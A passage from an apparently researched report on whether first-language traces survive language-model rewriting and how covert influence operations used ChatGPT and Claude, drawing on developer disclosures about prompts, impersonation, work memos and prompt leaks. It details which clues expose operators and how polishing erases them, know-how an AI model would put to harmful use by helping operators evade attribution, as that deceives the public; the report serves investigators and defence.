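|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling, articles and verb endings | Removed | Removed | Removed |
| Correct but unidiomatic phrasing | Mostly kept | Partly removed | Mostly removed |
| Habits of framing an argument | Kept | Mostly kept | Partly removed |
| Anecdotes, opinions and customs | Kept | Kept | Mostly kept |

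Nobody has counted the traces of each kind, so the lower rows are the least certain. The last row is based on a suggestion by Uluslu and colleagues. They suggest that passages about a writer's customs or outlook are hard to neutralise even with the names masked, which may explain why Hindi and Chinese speakers remained easier to identify. If that is right, part of the 28.7% has little to do with language. That part would also be less useful for identifying a covert operator, who is trying to invent someone else's anecdotes and opinions.

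### Research papers before and after 2016

Learners' essays contain a lot of traces to begin with. Utami and Sasano, in their April 2026 study, worked with text that had far fewer. They fine-tuned two small open-weight models, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B and Google's Gemma 3 12B, on 1,600 research abstracts from 1999 to 2021. They then tested them on the titles and abstracts of 1,200 papers in computational linguistics, 50 for each of eight language varieties in each of three periods. The varieties were American English, British English, French, German, Italian, Chinese, Japanese and Korean, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. In a separate experiment, they had other models rewrite the same abstracts. These are the shares that each classifier labelled correctly:

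| Papers from | Qwen, as published | Qwen, after GPT-4o's rewriting | Gemma, as published | Gemma, after GPT-4o's rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2015 | 72.8% | 47.5% | 71.8% | 53.5% |
| 2016 to 2022 | 65.0% | 44.6% | 62.8% | 41.7% |
| 2023 to 2025 | 63.3% | 42.8% | 61.5% | 40.0% |

Accuracy on the published abstracts fell by eight or nine points after 2016 and by less than two after 2023, when researchers had ChatGPT. (Utami and Sasano give Gemma's last overall score as 59.0%, but their results for the eight varieties average 61.5%.) For both classifiers, only the earlier fall was statistically significant. Accuracy may still have changed after 2023. With 400 abstracts per period, Qwen's results are compatible with anything from a small rise to a fall of about eight points.

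Utami and Sasano connect the earlier fall with neural machine translation. Older services assembled translations largely from words and phrases matched in existing translations, which often produced stilted text. A neural system encodes the whole sentence and then generates the translation word by word, usually much more fluently. Google began to switch to this method in 2016, six years before ChatGPT. A Japanese researcher could then draft a sentence in Japanese and get decent English back.

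A month earlier, in *Can We Still Hear the Accent?*, Utami and Sasano had reported the same decline but attributed more of it to language models. They wrote that native-language signals were disappearing because AI tools rewrite distinctive phrasing into standard American English. That version had no significance tests. With the tests added, the data fit a slow decline that began before language models became popular.

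Machine translation is a plausible cause of the fall after 2016, but nobody knows which of these authors used it. Computational linguists also changed what they wrote about in those years, as most of the field took up neural networks. Information about topics was available to the classifiers, because their input included the titles and the researchers don't describe masking anything. If Japanese and German authors had once favoured different problems and later worked on the same ones, accuracy would have fallen without any change in their English. Stehwien and Padó found in 2015 that topics supplied many of the useful clues in papers from this field.

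The rewriting experiment is better evidence about language, because a rewritten abstract keeps its topic. The researchers averaged results from three instructions, which asked the model to proofread the text, correct its grammar and phrasing, or bring it to the standard of a high-quality publication. No classifier judged text that the same model had rewritten. GPT-4o's rewriting lowered accuracy by 18 to 25 points, about twice the total decline between the first period and the last. Gemma's rewriting lowered the Qwen classifier's accuracy on the oldest papers to 38.0%.

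These scores are still about three times what guessing would achieve, though the abstracts' topics must account for some of that accuracy. Rewriting also lowered the scores for recent abstracts about as much as for old ones. The drop would presumably have been smaller if most authors in 2023 to 2025 had already had a model rewrite their whole abstract. Utami and Sasano treat their experiment as an upper bound on current practice because researchers tend to use these tools on only occasional sentences. An influence operator has no reason to limit rewriting in that way.

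### American English, Korean and the Chinese exception

Rewriting can remove regional traces as well as foreign ones, and the results for British authors show this most clearly. The Qwen classifier recognised 56% of British abstracts from before 2016, but 11% after GPT-4o had rewritten them. Even without this rewriting, it recognised only 28% of British abstracts from 2023 to 2025. Utami and Sasano report that the classifiers mostly mistook British papers for American ones, as one would expect if their argument about American training text is right. Spelling changes, such as "colour" to "color", may explain some of this.

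*AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024) found a similar shift in human writers. Indian and American participants wrote short texts about food, festivals and public figures, and an email asking for leave, some with a model that suggested how to continue each sentence. The suggestions made Indians write slightly more like unassisted Americans, and had an even smaller effect in the other direction. A grammar checker found no significant drop in the Indians' errors, so the change wasn't just error correction.

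The researchers also trained one classifier on the unassisted texts and another on the assisted ones. The first distinguished Indian from American writers with 90.6% accuracy and the second with 83.5%. On the emails, which gave writers no reason to mention Diwali or Thanksgiving, accuracy was 82.9% without suggestions and 60.0% with them, not much better than the 50% expected from guessing.

Rewritten English can look Korean to a classifier, not only American. The precision and recall that Utami and Sasano publish imply that each of their classifiers labelled 106 of the 400 recent abstracts as Korean, although only 50 were. After GPT-4o rewrote the abstracts, the Gemma classifier labelled roughly half of them Korean. Korean had become a default guess for polished recent English, much as Spanish was GPT-4o's default for paraphrased essays. One possible reason is that the researchers found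 few older Korean papers, so the Korean training examples may have been more recent than the others.

American authors also became harder for the Gemma classifier to recognise. It identified 72% of their recent abstracts as published but only 51% after GPT-4o rewrote them, assigning nearly half to some other variety. On the oldest papers, however, the Qwen classifier recognised slightly more American authors after rewriting than before. Changes in grammar also suggest that the writing is not simply becoming more American. French, German and Italian authors had used articles such as "the" more often than East Asian authors, but by 2023 to 2025 their use had dropped towards the East Asian level. Utami and Sasano interpret this as a move towards a neutral style that models tend to produce, rather than towards native English.

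The American result is as important as the foreign ones for someone investigating a covert account. A classifier trained on unassisted writing may label an American native speaker as foreign if they run every post through a chatbot. Neither of the 2026 studies measured a false-positive rate for such people on social media.

Chinese authors were the main exception to the decline. The Gemma classifier's F1 score for Chinese was 0.81 on papers up to 2015 and 0.89 on those from 2023 to 2025, while its score for Japanese fell from 0.76 to 0.51. Utami and Sasano suggest that Chinese researchers use Chinese models, partly because access to Western ones is restricted, and that these models may normalise English differently. They call this speculative and have no record of what any author used. The papers' subjects might also have helped the classifier, since an abstract about a Chinese-language dataset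 is a fairly good hint of the author's first language. Uluslu and colleagues had shown in their work on misleading clues that models readily use such hints even when told not to.

Rewriting does remove some Chinese traces. The Qwen classifier identified 86% of the recent Chinese abstracts in their published form and 55% after GPT-4o rewrote them. When it labelled a rewritten abstract "Chinese", it was still correct about 89% of the time, so rewriting hid many authors but left a recognisable group.

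### Could a retrained classifier recover the lost traces?

GPT-4o received no special training for the essay test, and Utami and Sasano trained their classifiers on abstracts published before ChatGPT existed. Investigators could instead train a classifier on rewritten texts by people whose first languages they know. As of early December 2026, the small comparison of Indians and Americans seems to be the only published study that has done this for first languages. No one seems to have tested first-language identification on rewritten social media posts.

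Retraining a classifier on rewritten texts can help only if those texts still differ by the writer's first language. Suppose a Turkish speaker and a German speaker each submit a draft to a model. If the model replaces their habits with new ones that still depend on the draft, a classifier can learn the new differences. If it turns both drafts into the same sentence, no classifier can tell the writers apart. Chen and Chen (2026), in *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals*, call the first case a shift and the second a collapse.

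One test measured tone rather than first language, using tweets, online comments and other short messages. After Llama 3.1 8B had polished the messages, a classifier kept only 42% of its ability to rank them by toxicity and 67% of its ability to rank them by politeness. Retraining it on polished messages recovered 39% of the loss on toxicity and 54% of the loss on politeness. The rest appears to be unrecoverable, at least for a classifier of that size.

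Rewriting weakened some signals much more than others. For each additional tenth of the words that a model changed, the toxicity signal fell by 9.7 points, while the signals for irony, sentiment and topic each fell by less than one point. Chen and Chen explain that polishing removes the features people ask a model to fix, such as swearing and repeated exclamation marks. Models correct grammatical errors for the same reason, and once a model has restored a missing "the", the sentence is identical to one by a writer who never left it out. Less conspicuous habits, such as how often a writer uses subordinate clauses, might change without disappearing, because nobody asks a model to fix them.

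Results for individual authors are similar. In *I Am No One*, Khan, He and colleagues (2026) had a model disguise the style of nine prolific reviewers. This cut a classifier's F1 score from 77 to 21 out of 100, and retraining the classifier raised the score only to 35.

Training a program on a tool's own output has worked much better for translation, given enough text. *On the Influence of Machine Translation on Language Origin Obfuscation* (Murauer, Tschuggnall and Specht, 2021) tested whether a program could identify the original language of texts that Google or Microsoft had translated into English. The program chose from ten answers, one of which was that the text was originally in English. On texts of 5 to 50 words, it was right 34% of the time for Google and 44% for Microsoft, and on texts of more than 1,000 words it was right more than 99% of the time.

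There are reasons to doubt that this result carries over to operators who draft in Russian and translate, though it would help investigators if it did. The sentences came from news sites, web pages and Wikipedia in each language, so those translated from Turkish probably mentioned Turkey more often. Murauer and colleagues also trained and tested separately for each translation service, so the program never had to handle text from an unknown service. They expected accuracy to fall as the services improved.

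Translations by a language model still seem to carry traces of the original language, at least when there is a lot of text to measure. Kunz (2026), in *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning*, trained 24 small models, each on English text that Gemma 3 27B had translated from a different language. Models whose source languages had similar grammar were better at predicting each other's text, as one would expect if the translations kept some of that grammar. But each model was trained on at least 100 megabytes of text, more than any troll account would post, and web pages from different countries also differ in subject, which may explain part of the result.

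Asking a chatbot to detect machine translation is no substitute for training a detector. *Human vs Machine Translation Detection* (2026) tested whether versions of Claude, Gemini and GPT-5 could tell machine translations into English from human ones. On a set of European Union texts, they did worse than chance, flagging 16% to 23% of the machine translations as machine-made and about 28% of the human ones.

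### From essays to covert accounts

Influence operators' posts differ from these test texts in ways that mostly make the investigator's job harder. A post is usually far shorter than a 193-word essay. An operator can reject a draft that still sounds odd and ask for another, whereas the researchers had each text rewritten only once. And if the model writes the post from a short instruction, there is no foreign draft to leave traces in it.

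Some operators, however, will edit the model's output by hand and introduce new mistakes. Uluslu and colleagues note that real writers go back and forth with a model in this way, which their experiment doesn't capture. An operator may also prefer a light edit, because a fully polished post can look out of place among angry comments.

The GPT models in both experiments are also old. A stronger model might recognise traces that GPT-4o missed, but operators can use stronger models too, and nobody has measured which side gains more. The best evidence on newer rewriters comes from van Nuenen (2026). *Voice Under Revision* tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 300 personal stories, some of them from Reddit. For each of the 13 features measured, all three models shifted the text in the same direction. They reduced the share of function words and of "I" and "me", for example, and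 made the vocabulary more varied.

The models made these changes even when the instruction was only to "rewrite" the story. Asking them to preserve the author's voice made the changes about a third smaller but didn't reverse them. Function words were among the main clues in the first classifiers of 2005, so there is little reason to think the newer models leave a first language more visible than GPT-4o-mini did. However, Van Nuenen didn't test that directly, and features can all shift in one direction while the differences between groups of writers remain.

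### Adding up many posts

An investigator's main advantage over the researchers is that a covert account may publish hundreds of posts. Even very weak evidence can add up. Take an invented account that claims to belong to an American, and suppose that each of its posts is 1.3 times as probable if the writer's first language is Russian as it is if the writer's first language is English. A single post is almost worthless. If the two languages were equally likely beforehand, the probability of Russian rises only from 50% to 57%. But if twenty posts are independent, their ratios multiply:

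$$1.3^{20} \approx 190$$

The evidence now favors Russian by 190 to 1, but the probability that the writer is a native Russian speaker also depends on how common such speakers are among these accounts. If they ran only one in a thousand, the probability would be about 16%, which would still be well worth a closer look.

All of this depends on the posts being independent, meaning that, for a writer of a given first language, the way one post leans gives no information about the way the next one will. This is never quite true of one person's posts, because people repeat themselves. It is much less true when a single language model has written or rewritten all the posts, because they then share that model's habits. If a classifier mistakes one of those habits for a trace of Russian, it will make the same mistake on all twenty posts.

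A standard formula gives an idea of the cost. If every pair of posts has the same correlation $r$, then $n$ posts are worth only as much as this number of independent ones:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)r}$$

With a correlation of 0.2, twenty posts provide as much evidence as about four independent ones, and the odds are 3 to 1 instead of 190 to 1. Collecting more posts hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed $1/r$, which is five here. Even ten thousand posts would leave the odds below 4 to 1.

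The investigator may not know that the posts are correlated, and may multiply their ratios as if they were independent. Suppose an American has a chatbot paraphrase all her posts, and the classifier leans slightly towards Spanish on any paraphrased text, as GPT-4o did. Twenty posts with a ratio of 1.3 each would yield odds of 190 to 1 that she is a native Spanish speaker, and another twenty would raise the odds to about 36,000 to 1.

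Rewriting pushes classifiers towards particular wrong answers. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) had three models polish texts by people whose age, gender, politics and personality were known. On the polished texts, classifiers trained on the originals lost about six points of F1 on average but mostly stayed above chance. With all three models, they labelled too many of the writers as older, male or Democratic. An investigator who combined such results across an account's posts would therefore grow more confident in a wrong profile, for example by taking a young Republican woman for an older Democrat.

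In principle, the investigator could correct for this by taking posts by ordinary Americans and ordinary Russians, having the operator's model rewrite them with the operator's instruction, and training the classifier on the results. Both groups would then show the model's habits, so the classifier would have to rely on whatever differences remained. The investigator would still need to measure the correlation between posts, by checking how often the classifier mislabels whole accounts rather than single posts. But all of this requires knowing which model the operator used and what the operator told it to do, and the posts alone rarely reveal either.

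## What covert operators asked language models to do, and what gave them away, 2024 to 2026

A company that runs a language model on its own servers can see which model an operator used and what the operator told it to do, details that posts rarely reveal. OpenAI has published some of what it learns this way. Its *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) describes five operations that the company had disrupted within three months, two from Russia and one each from China, Iran and Israel.

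The operators mostly wanted ordinary help with writing. They used the models to draft comments and articles, translate, proofread, and invent names and biographies for social media accounts. People working for Doppelganger, a Russian operation already known to researchers, used them to write comments in five languages and edit articles in English and French. OpenAI's *IUVM* (2024) describes similar proofreading of English and French articles for an Iranian website.

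OpenAI concluded that all five operations produced more text, with fewer language errors, than their staff could have managed alone. It gave no error counts, although it could have compared the operators' drafts with the versions its models returned.

All five operations supplemented model output with text written by people and memes copied from elsewhere. Ben Nimmo, who wrote DFRLab's guide to Russian trolls and had since joined OpenAI, said in remarks published by the Los Angeles broadcaster LAist that the operators were mixing human and model text, not giving up on human writing. The same operation can therefore post both polished and unpolished English. OpenAI nicknamed one of the Russian operations "Bad Grammar", which suggests that the models had not fixed all of its English.

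### From proofreading to impersonation

Later operators asked for translation as well as correction. OpenAI's *Operation “VAGue Focus”* (2025) describes people, probably in China, who posed as journalists and consultants in Europe or Turkey. They wrote messages in Chinese, had ChatGPT translate them into English, and posted some as replies to journalists and researchers. In one message, they offered $2,000 an hour for an interview about American economic policy.

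Other operators had the model write in character, without first drafting the text in their own language. In OpenAI's *STORM-2035* (2025), someone working for a probably Iranian operation asked in Persian for batches of short comments in English and Spanish. The comments then appeared on X under the names of supposed residents of the target countries. In OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), the operators asked in Chinese for comments in which invented Americans from various backgrounds complained that data centres were raising their electricity bills.

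Scammers have also asked models for this kind of cultural mimicry. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a group, very likely in Cambodia, that posed as American lawyers and asked for replies in "American English" or in a lawyer's style.

The clearest request to remove first-language traces became public in August 2026. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), operators promoting a supposed think tank, the International Burke Institute, told ChatGPT to hide any linguistic clues that they were Russian. So at least some operators know that their English can give them away. Uluslu and colleagues found that ordinary paraphrasing already hides much of the evidence of a writer's first language, but no published test seems to measure how much more an explicit instruction would hide.

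The Iranian operators behind "Bogus Bylines", which OpenAI exposed in October 2026, wanted editors to accept their articles. They wrote under seven invented names, mostly posing as American freelance journalists. *Iran's Borrowed Faces* (Mina, 2026) reports that they gave ChatGPT an English draft and asked it to assess the draft against a particular publication's submission guidelines. ChatGPT suggested revisions, the operators approved them, and ChatGPT then wrote the email to the editor.

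A model can also imitate one real person. Anthropic, which makes Claude, reported in September 2026 that an operator had given Claude about 8,400 Telegram posts by an Iranian activist and told it to write like him. According to Mina, the operator used the results in conversations with people who did not know about the impersonation. Native language identification would help little here if, as seems likely, the operator and the activist both grew up speaking Persian. Someone who doubted the messages would have to compare them with the activist's known writing, which the operator had given Claude to copy.

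### How the published text read

The best evidence that the polishing worked is that editors accepted the Iranian articles. OpenAI found almost 100 of them in more than a dozen publications. One column reached the *Port St. Joe Star*, a Florida weekly whose publisher considered it thoughtful and suitable for his readers. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence operations at Clemson University, said in NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) that the text "read authentic" and that an Iranian operation would have struggled far more to achieve this a few years earlier.

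Acceptance doesn't prove that the English contained no traces of Persian. Publications often print work by people who write English as a second language, and editors correct it. The Florida publisher also had reason to trust the column because it came through PeaceVoice, which had supplied his paper for years. Another outlet, Daily Kos, lets anyone post in its community section without advance review.

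These articles would make a good test of how much of the writers' first language still shows after ChatGPT revised their drafts. They are longer than tweets, there are almost 100 of them, and OpenAI presumably has some of the English drafts. Nobody seems to have published such a test. An outside researcher could run a classifier on the published versions, but would need the drafts to measure what ChatGPT removed.

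Many other operations published texts so short that they would have revealed little even if people had written them unaided. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes "High Five", in which a marketing company in the Philippines generated thousands of comments, typically no more than ten words long.

The Philippine comments, written in English and Taglish (a mix of English and Tagalog) about Philippine politics, also had no foreign accent to hide. Some operators choose a cover story that would explain an accent. In one of the Chinese cases from June 2026, operators messaging a YouTuber posed partly as Chinese immigrants in the United States, so a missing "the" or "a" would have looked natural.

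Employing native speakers is another way to avoid mistakes. "Dark Clark", the Russian operation in the October 2026 report, ran a fake research centre and recruited people in Latin America to work for it. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that these employees wrote much of what the centre published, apparently without knowing who they were working for.

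Even so, some tells persisted. The Russian operators in the August case ran or monitored about a dozen Telegram channels, including "American Observer", which posed as an American outlet. Its profile contained the phrase "a totally unhackneyed perspective on hazzy". "Unhackneyed" may be a dictionary translation of the Russian *neizbityi*, "not trite", but the meaning of "hazzy" is unclear. One of the ChatGPT users had generated the channel's profile picture. OpenAI does not say who wrote the profile text, but probably no one had asked a current model to check it.

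The Burke Institute's website contained a more specific clue, an article about Germany that mentioned "the Svetofor coalition". It meant the government of Social Democrats, Liberals and Greens, which Germans call the traffic-light coalition after the parties' colours. *Svetofor* means "traffic light" in Russian and several other Slavic languages, and an English or German speaker would almost never think of using it. OpenAI concluded that someone had probably written the article in a Slavic language and put it through translation software.

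That clue is much stronger evidence than a missing "the", but it would not have settled where the institute came from, because the institute claimed to be in Israel and a Russian-speaking Israeli could have made the same slip. OpenAI also found signs that a handful of real people in Israel may have represented the institute, but could not determine how they were connected to the operators in Russia.

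OpenAI says its models did not produce the website's articles, so both pieces of odd English it picked out come from text it doesn't attribute to ChatGPT. It points out no Russian traces in the comments ChatGPT wrote. That fits the idea that the model hid them, although OpenAI doesn't describe a systematic search. Investigators may do better to look at the parts of an operation that nobody polished, such as profiles, menus and old web pages.

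### What the prompts revealed

Readers of a polished comment may no longer be able to tell where its writer comes from, but the developer often can, because most of these operators gave their instructions in their own language. These are some of the cases that OpenAI reported:

| Reported | Operation | Language of prompts | Texts produced | Supposed authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | "Sneer Review" | Mostly Chinese | Comments in English, Chinese and Urdu | Unrelated social media users |
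| June 2025 | "VAGue Focus" | Chinese | English posts and messages | Journalists and consultants in Europe or Turkey |
| June 2025 | STORM-2035 | Persian | Comments in English and Spanish | Residents of the target countries |
| June 2026 | "Data Center Bandwagon" | Chinese | Comments in English and Chinese | Americans, including Chinese immigrants |
| August 2026 | Burke Institute | Russian | Comments, mostly in English | A think tank and everyday users |
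| October 2026 | "Bogus Bylines" | Mostly Persian | English articles, comments in English and Persian | Western journalists |

An operator has practical reasons to do this. People give the most precise instructions in the language they know best, and someone with weak English may need a summary of what an account has published. In the August case, one operator repeatedly asked for Russian summaries of the Telegram channels' activity, which the staff of a real American outlet would have little need for.

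The language of a prompt doesn't identify the user's country any more than a first language does. It also isn't suspicious by itself, since many people write to chatbots in Russian or Chinese and ask for English, often for a job application or a letter to a landlord. The operators also used VPNs, which disguise a user's location, but ordinary people in Russia and China need them too because OpenAI blocks access from both countries. A rule that flagged everyone who prompted in Russian through a VPN and asked for natural English would mostly catch people who have nothing to do with influence operations.

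The text itself is much stronger evidence, because OpenAI can search social media for comments that its models generated. If a ChatGPT user writing in Chinese requests a comment that then appears under an American's name, and the same account generated comments for several other supposed Americans, there are few innocent explanations. In "Sneer Review", OpenAI saw accounts generate 220 comments about a TikTok video attacking a Pakistani activist. The video displayed 199 comments, so most of them probably came from the operation.

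Distinctive vocabulary in prompts can further narrow down who wrote them. OpenAI's June 2026 report describes a second Chinese operation, "Tech and Tariffs", whose prompts used terms typical of China's police and security system, including in requests to assess the risk that protests posed to public opinion. One user called the operation's accounts a "water army", a common Chinese expression for groups of accounts that flood a discussion. This is author profiling applied to prompts instead of published text. OpenAI inferred that the users were probably supporting the Communist Party's interests, but could not identify their institution.

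Outsiders can check little of this. OpenAI's reports include screenshots of the posts but usually describe the prompts without quoting them, so readers have to trust the company on the most important evidence. DFRLab had to trust Facebook in much the same way when it investigated Secondary Infektion.

### Working hours and Chinese characters

OpenAI also considers when people use its models. In "VAGue Focus", the accounts were mostly active during business hours in mainland China. This suggests people were doing a job, and it rules out anyone keeping normal hours in Europe or Turkey, where the operators claimed to be. It is much less useful for distinguishing mainland China from Taiwan, Singapore, the Philippines and Hong Kong, which keep the same time.

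In a case from the February 2026 report, people using several ChatGPT accounts to write English emails to American officials and policy analysts claimed to work for a Hong Kong consultancy. They too were active in mainland business hours, but a Hong Kong office would show the same pattern. Their use of simplified Chinese characters was a better clue, because these are standard on the mainland, while Hong Kong typically uses traditional ones. OpenAI took this to suggest that the users were on the mainland, though it can't be certain because many mainlanders live and work in Hong Kong.

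Chinese characters can also suggest the wrong origin. The website of the supposed Turkish consultancy in "VAGue Focus" had Turkish and English versions, and the English menu contained two Chinese characters meaning "contact us", the only Chinese text on the site. They contradicted the cover story, and any visitor could see them. But they were traditional characters, so anyone who applied the reasoning from the Hong Kong case would look to Taiwan or Hong Kong first. They might also have come with a website template.

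Investigators without access to a developer's data can study posting times. IBTimes UK's *Israeli-Linked Project Reportedly Using AI to Generate Fake Iranian Victims* describes work by Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, on a network of accounts that posed as Iranian opponents of the government. The accounts posted mainly during Israeli working hours and from desktop computers. Posting times are weak evidence of which country the accounts were run from, because Tehran is only half an hour ahead of Israel in summer and an hour and a half ahead in winter. The pattern is better evidence that the accounts' owners were at work, since ordinary protesters would probably post from their phones and in the evening too.

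The same article describes a separate pro-monarchy campaign that the Israeli newspapers *Haaretz* and *TheMarker* investigated. The campaign recruited native Persian speakers to run fake accounts, so its posts could have sounded native without a language model. The reporters learned of it from five people with direct knowledge of the project.

### Reports to the boss

In 2015, Andrei Soshnikov needed an insider to get the Internet Research Agency's written assignments. Ten years later, some operators were disclosing similar documents to OpenAI by asking its models for help with office work.

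The users behind "Sneer Review" had ChatGPT write a performance review describing how they had set up and run the operation, including timelines, the platforms they targeted, and instructions for maintaining the accounts. OpenAI found that the accounts' activity on social media closely matched the review. One user claimed to work for the Chinese Propaganda Department, but OpenAI could not verify this.

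In the June 2026 case, the operators' work reports gave OpenAI information that posts in flawless English would not have revealed. The reports helped OpenAI understand who was paying for "Data Center Bandwagon", and it concluded that the operators were probably a social media team at a private Chinese technology company working for provincial governments. The reports also described plans to avoid detection on Facebook, including building believable everyday personas, keeping backup accounts, and separating the accounts' activity to hide their coordination.

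The Russians behind "Dark Clark" used ChatGPT mostly to report to their superiors. Their memos described operations that nobody had publicly attributed to Russia. In one, they claimed to have impersonated an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis. A Peruvian outlet had reported one such event, which supports the claim. Linvill thought the Russians were trying to save themselves work, and that this "helped get them caught".

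The operators had reasons to exaggerate in memos to their bosses, however. NPR reports that they also took credit for events they had not caused. According to The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI: Iran made fake journalists to send global media anti-US, Israel hoaxes* (2026), OpenAI found that both the Russian and the Iranian operation inflated their effectiveness with questionable or plainly deceitful methods. An investigator who believed every memo would blame Russia for events Russians had nothing to do with. The memos are good evidence of who wrote them and what the writers wanted, but much weaker evidence of what they achieved.

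Even with such documents, OpenAI often does not name the organisation responsible. In the Russian case, it found signs of a connection to a group known as Politology or La Compania, but did not attribute the campaign to that group. Other researchers have described the group as a successor to Prigozhin's influence operations. OpenAI thought the Iranian operation looked like the work of a company for hire, but could not identify the company. Both attributions are therefore near the lower end of the scale Smith and colleagues use.

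### Links to known accounts, and evidence outside the model

Operators who return after an exposure often keep some of their old accounts or websites. OpenAI connected one ChatGPT account to STORM-2035 because articles generated with it appeared on the site al-sarira, which other researchers had already linked to that operation. According to OpenAI's *Operation “STORM-2035”* (2024), Microsoft had already reported some of the websites, and Meta, which owns Instagram, later confirmed that an Instagram account OpenAI had found was connected to Iran.

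A reused name can be enough to start a search. Iran Journal's *Erfundene Journalisten* (2026) points out that "Michael Harrison", one of the seven invented journalists, had already appeared in March, when Meta stopped an Iranian campaign. The name could still be used as a byline with editors who had not followed Meta's announcements.

Some links are only suggestive. An X account that posted a "Tech and Tariffs" cartoon had also posted images of the Philippine president that appeared in an earlier Chinese operation. OpenAI says this does not establish a connection, since accounts can copy each other's pictures.

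Coordinated behaviour can also link accounts, even when the source of their text is unknown. In late 2025, a group of X accounts complained that someone had stolen their ChatGPT data. OpenAI says the claims were false, and none of the posts appeared to come from its models. But the accounts repeatedly shared posts from "Tech and Tariffs", and members of both groups quoted the same post by an unrelated user within a few hours. All the accounts that quoted it had been created in late 2025 and had few or no followers. X suspended them, apparently without prompting from OpenAI.

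The age of an account can also help expose an operation. Many Facebook accounts in "High Five" had no friends and had first uploaded a profile picture in mid-December 2024. The main account in "VAGue Focus" dated from 2014. It had posted under another name for three days, then posted nothing until 2024. OpenAI considered this typical of a hijacked account, which would also explain its 17,000 followers.

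Anyone can now see some technical evidence. X, for example, shows which regional version of its app an account connects through. The Jerusalem Post describes a network whose accounts claimed to be in Scotland, England or Ireland and used names such as Lucy and Fiona. They used VPNs, so X showed them in Britain or the United States, but many were connected through the "Iran Android App" or the "West Asia Android App". Similar information on social media accounts belonging to "Ervin B. Hoskins", one of the fake American journalists, also pointed to Iran.

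Like a foreign accent, the "West Asia" connection contradicts Lucy's cover story more clearly than it identifies her operator. The region covers many countries, and an Iranian who moved to Glasgow might still have a phone set up in Tehran. But a language model can't hide this clue, because it changes only what Lucy writes, and an operator who wanted her to look Scottish would have to change how the phone connects.

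A false front can also fail because its claims are easy to check. OpenAI examined 36 articles that the Burke Institute attributed to its experts and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere. One paper on migration carried the name of an Australian professor of food science. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* adds that the institute listed at least three of the council's current and former experts, none of whom had heard of it. A journalist could have discovered this with a search engine and a few emails, without having to spot any Russian phrases.

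### The operations that developers do not report

All of these operators were caught, so they are a poor guide to operators in general. Prompting in one's own language probably makes detection easier, which means that people who do it will be overrepresented in the reports. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 operations use a company's models. Half prompt in their own language, and the company detects 60% of them. The other half prompt in English through an ordinary American connection, and it detects 10% of those:

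| | Operations | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt in their own language | 50 | 30 |
| Prompt in English | 50 | 5 |

About 86% of the detected operations would have prompted in their own language, even though only half of all operations did. Because the real detection rates are unknown, the table of OpenAI's cases can't show how many operators are careless or whether they are becoming more careful.

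Companies also choose which cases to publish. According to The Jerusalem Post, OpenAI counted 30 covert operations over two and a half years. Each OpenAI report describes a selection of the company's recent work. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers December 2025 to August 2026, and the company states that its cases are the most notable and novel ones, not typical misuse. An operation that used a model only to correct spelling might never appear in such a report, even if that kind is the most common.

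Each developer sees only its own part of an operation. OpenAI reported in the October 2025 edition of *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) that more and more of the people it banned seemed to be using several models. The Russian operation in OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025), for instance, came back after an earlier ban and used other companies' tools to make its videos. If an operator drafts with one company's model and polishes with another's, the second company may see only an English text and a request to improve it.

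When an operator runs an open-weight model on their own computer, no developer can see how they use it. The operator can prompt it in Russian, tell it to hide every trace of Russian, and have it write the monthly report. Outsiders may then have to rely on mistakes in the published text, such as those on the Russian-run CopyCop websites.

A case OpenAI reported in February 2026 gave it an unusual view of this hidden activity. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The user later asked it to edit status reports, which indicated that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT. They described a much larger effort involving at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts, and AI models, especially Chinese ones, running on the operators' own machines. OpenAI then found online activity consistent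 with some of the tactics in the reports. If the user had also used one of those local models for the editing, OpenAI would have known only about the request ChatGPT refused.

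## Traces that remain in machine-written text, 2025 to 2026

An operator who runs a language model on their own computer hides their prompts from AI developers, but may still publish pieces of them by accident. This happened at CopyCop, a network of websites posing as news outlets, some of which impersonated real French newspapers and broadcasters. It spread fabricated and slanted stories for Storm-1516, a pro-Russian influence operation. VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign interference online, and Insikt Group, the research arm of the security company Recorded Future, published reports on it in 2025. In *Propaganda Forensics*, Icard, Vuichard and colleagues (2026) then studied 2,646 of CopyCop's French articles from 84 websites, covering December 2024 to December 2025. They collected only what they could still reach, because the sites were already disappearing.

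### Prompt leaks on the CopyCop websites

A prompt leak is part of the instructions given to a model, or its comments on them, left in published text. Icard and colleagues had Qwen3.6-35B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, look for leaks in every article. It flagged 238 articles, or 9%, and at least one on 50 of the 84 websites:

| Kind of leak | Articles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Comments on the task | 115 | A note that the original article does not mention President Macron |
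| An assigned role | 81 | "expert with over 30 years of experience" |
| Stray English | 42 | "Toutef however" |

These counts are approximate, because nobody compared the model's flags with a person's. Some of the stray English may not come from a language model. One example, "Subscribe to get the latest posts sent to your email", is also the standard wording of a sign-up box in WordPress, a common program for building websites.

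A better example is "Toutef however", which begins with most of *toutefois*, French for "however", and switches to English mid-word. In 2016 an investigator might have suspected an English speaker. The more likely cause now is a model trained mostly on English text, so the mistake is not evidence of the operator's first language.

The most revealing leak is at the top of an article about Ghislaine Maxwell, an associate of the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. It is a checklist on which the model marked off ten instructions:

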